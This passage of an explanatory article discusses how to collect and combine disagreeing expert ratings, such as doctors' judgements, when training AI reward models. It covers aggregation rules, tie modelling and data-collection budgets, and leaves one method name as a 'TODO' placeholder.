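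People may not follow the framework they declare, though. A developer could test this by hiding some of each doctor's choices and predicting them from other doctors' choices. If the choices of doctors who declared the same framework predict the hidden choices no better than those of the rest of the panel, the declaration adds little to the prediction.

That test needs several experts per framework. If only one psychiatrist says she takes a safety-first approach, nobody can separate the effect of the approach from that of her personal habits. Even three frameworks with four psychiatrists each would require 12 people.

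### Choosing whose score to use

A model that keeps several scores still has to give the user an answer. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* compares training separate models for different groups to moving from an election with one winner to one with several. With separate models, someone must still decide which model each user gets.

For a crisis hotline, Jafari and colleagues suggest giving more weight to experts whose philosophy suits that setting. But developers of a general-purpose chatbot can't know in advance whether a user will be casually exploring ways to cope or in immediate danger. How to choose a framework during the conversation, based on what the user says, remains an open problem. Jafari and colleagues also suggest that strong disagreement between experts should trigger more cautious behaviour or human review.

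If the developer wants one answer for everybody, the rule for combining groups matters. In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), 90% of people value one answer at 0.5 and another at 1. The other 10% also value the first at 0.5, but they find the second offensive and value it at −10. The table shows the results of applying three rules to this case and to the divided panel, ignoring any penalty for moving away from the starting model.

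| Rule | Example with the offensive answer | Divided panel |
|---|---|---|
| Highest pooled score | Offensive answer, with 56% of choices | X, with 58% of choices |
| Highest average across people | Other answer, by 0.5 to −0.1 | X |
| Smallest loss for the worst-off group | Other answer about 95% of the time | X and Y half the time each |

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* argues that the average reward across raters is the best target for a single language model, and shows that learning it requires information about the raters. Chidambaram and colleagues prefer a rule that limits how much any group loses compared with its own ideal model.

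Averaging scores across groups requires the same units for every group, but a group that chooses more consistently gets larger score gaps. Its preferences would then count for more in the average, even if it cared no more about the outcome. If a group never picks one of two answers in 100 comparisons, the gap between their scores could be 5 or 10, and that difference could change which answer has the higher average.

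### What the data must record

Most of these models need information that the usual dataset leaves out.

| Information | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Rater identifiers | Estimating each expert's reliability, scale or weights, and finding groups from linked choices |
| Several experts on the same pair | Measuring agreement without differences between prompts getting in the way |
| All three pairs among three answers | Testing for cycles and fitting models that allow them |
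| Repeats by the same expert | Separating lasting differences from occasion noise |
| Ties | Separating indifference from an inconsistent preference |
| Ratings on each criterion | Fitting separate scores and changing their weights later |

Ties also need a model that can use them. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) uses the Davidson model, which adds a third outcome to the Bradley–Terry formula. The chances of the three outcomes are in the proportions:

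A wins : B wins : tie = e^r(A) : e^r(B) : ν × e^((r(A) + r(B))/2)

ν controls how common ties are. If it is 1, a third of comparisons between equally good answers end in a tie, and this falls to 24% when the score gap is 2. *TODO*, another training method that allows ties, calls its labels "ternary preferences". Chidambaram and colleagues use the same term for choices among three answers, which provide different information.

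Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices reveal only which way a population leans on a pair. To learn how much people persistently differ as well, a developer needs repeated judgements from the same person, and to learn how often people have no preference, a developer needs a tie or abstain option.

Their result for repeats gives the part of disagreement that comes from lasting differences as the rate at which two experts disagree minus the rate at which one expert disagrees with herself. On the divided panel, these rates are 48.7% and 18%, so lasting differences add 30.7 percentage points. On the undecided panel, both rates are 48.7%, so lasting differences add nothing. If doctors remembered their first choices, lasting differences would look larger than they are.

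Saravanan and colleagues tested their methods only on synthetic data that they built to match the theory. The tests show that the calculations work when the assumptions hold, but they don't measure how much of the disagreement among real experts is persistent.

### Two ways to spend 3,000 judgements

A developer who can afford 3,000 judgements from doctors could collect one judgement on each of 3,000 pairs, or three on each of 1,000 pairs. In the second plan, the three judgements of a pair could come from three doctors, or from two doctors, one of whom judges the pair again weeks later.

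The table compares the plans, assuming that doctors agree as often as Lv and colleagues' experts did (kappa of 0.428) and that a doctor reverses her own choice 15% of the time. The 15% figure is invented. The margins are approximate 95% margins of error.

| Question | 3,000 pairs once | 1,000 pairs, three doctors each | 1,000 pairs, two doctors and a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often do doctors prefer the more urgent answer? | ±1.8 points | ±2.4 points | ±2.6 points |
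| How often do two doctors agree on a pair? | Can't show | ±2 points | ±3 points |
| How often does a doctor repeat her choice? | Can't show | Can't show | ±2 points |

The first plan gives the most precise averages because votes on the same pair partly duplicate each other. Three votes on each of 1,000 pairs give about the same precision as 3,000 / (1 + 2 × 0.428) = 1,616 votes on separate pairs. The first plan also trains the reward model on three times as many prompts. If the doctors share a standard, this plan is probably better for training, since random errors in individual labels tend to cancel out across similar pairs.

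Rater identifiers make the first plan more informative. If three doctors each judge 1,000 randomly assigned pairs, and one picks the longer answer 60% of the time while another picks it 45% of the time, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The developer can detect this difference in standards even though no two doctors judged the same pair. But the developer can't tell how often the doctors would disagree about a particular pair, or detect differences unrelated to the features it has measured.

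With three doctors per pair, the developer can measure agreement directly and compare doctors on the same pairs. A majority vote also reduces random errors in the labels. But a two-to-one split doesn't show whether the dissenter would make the same choice again.

We can use the repeats to answer that question on average. Under the assumptions in the table, two doctors disagree on about 29% of pairs, and one doctor disagrees with herself on 15%. Lasting differences between doctors would then account for about 14 percentage points, or nearly half of the disagreement.

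None of these plans can reliably classify a single pair as contested or just close. Saravanan and colleagues give a formula for how much data would guarantee a correct classification. For 95% confidence about one pair whose true values lie 0.2 from the cutoffs, the formula gives about 3,800 repeated judgements and 15,000 ordinary ones. Those figures cover the worst case, and far fewer judgements would often be enough, though three would be too few.

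A mixed plan keeps most of the variety in the pairs. Saravanan and colleagues suggest collecting repeats on a smaller subset of an ordinary dataset. The developer could have doctors judge 2,100 pairs once and spend the other 900 judgements on 300 randomly chosen pairs, each judged by two doctors and then judged again by one of them. This would cover 2,400 pairs and measure disagreement between doctors to within about 5 points and a doctor's disagreement with herself to within about 4, which is precise enough to detect a 14-point difference between the two.
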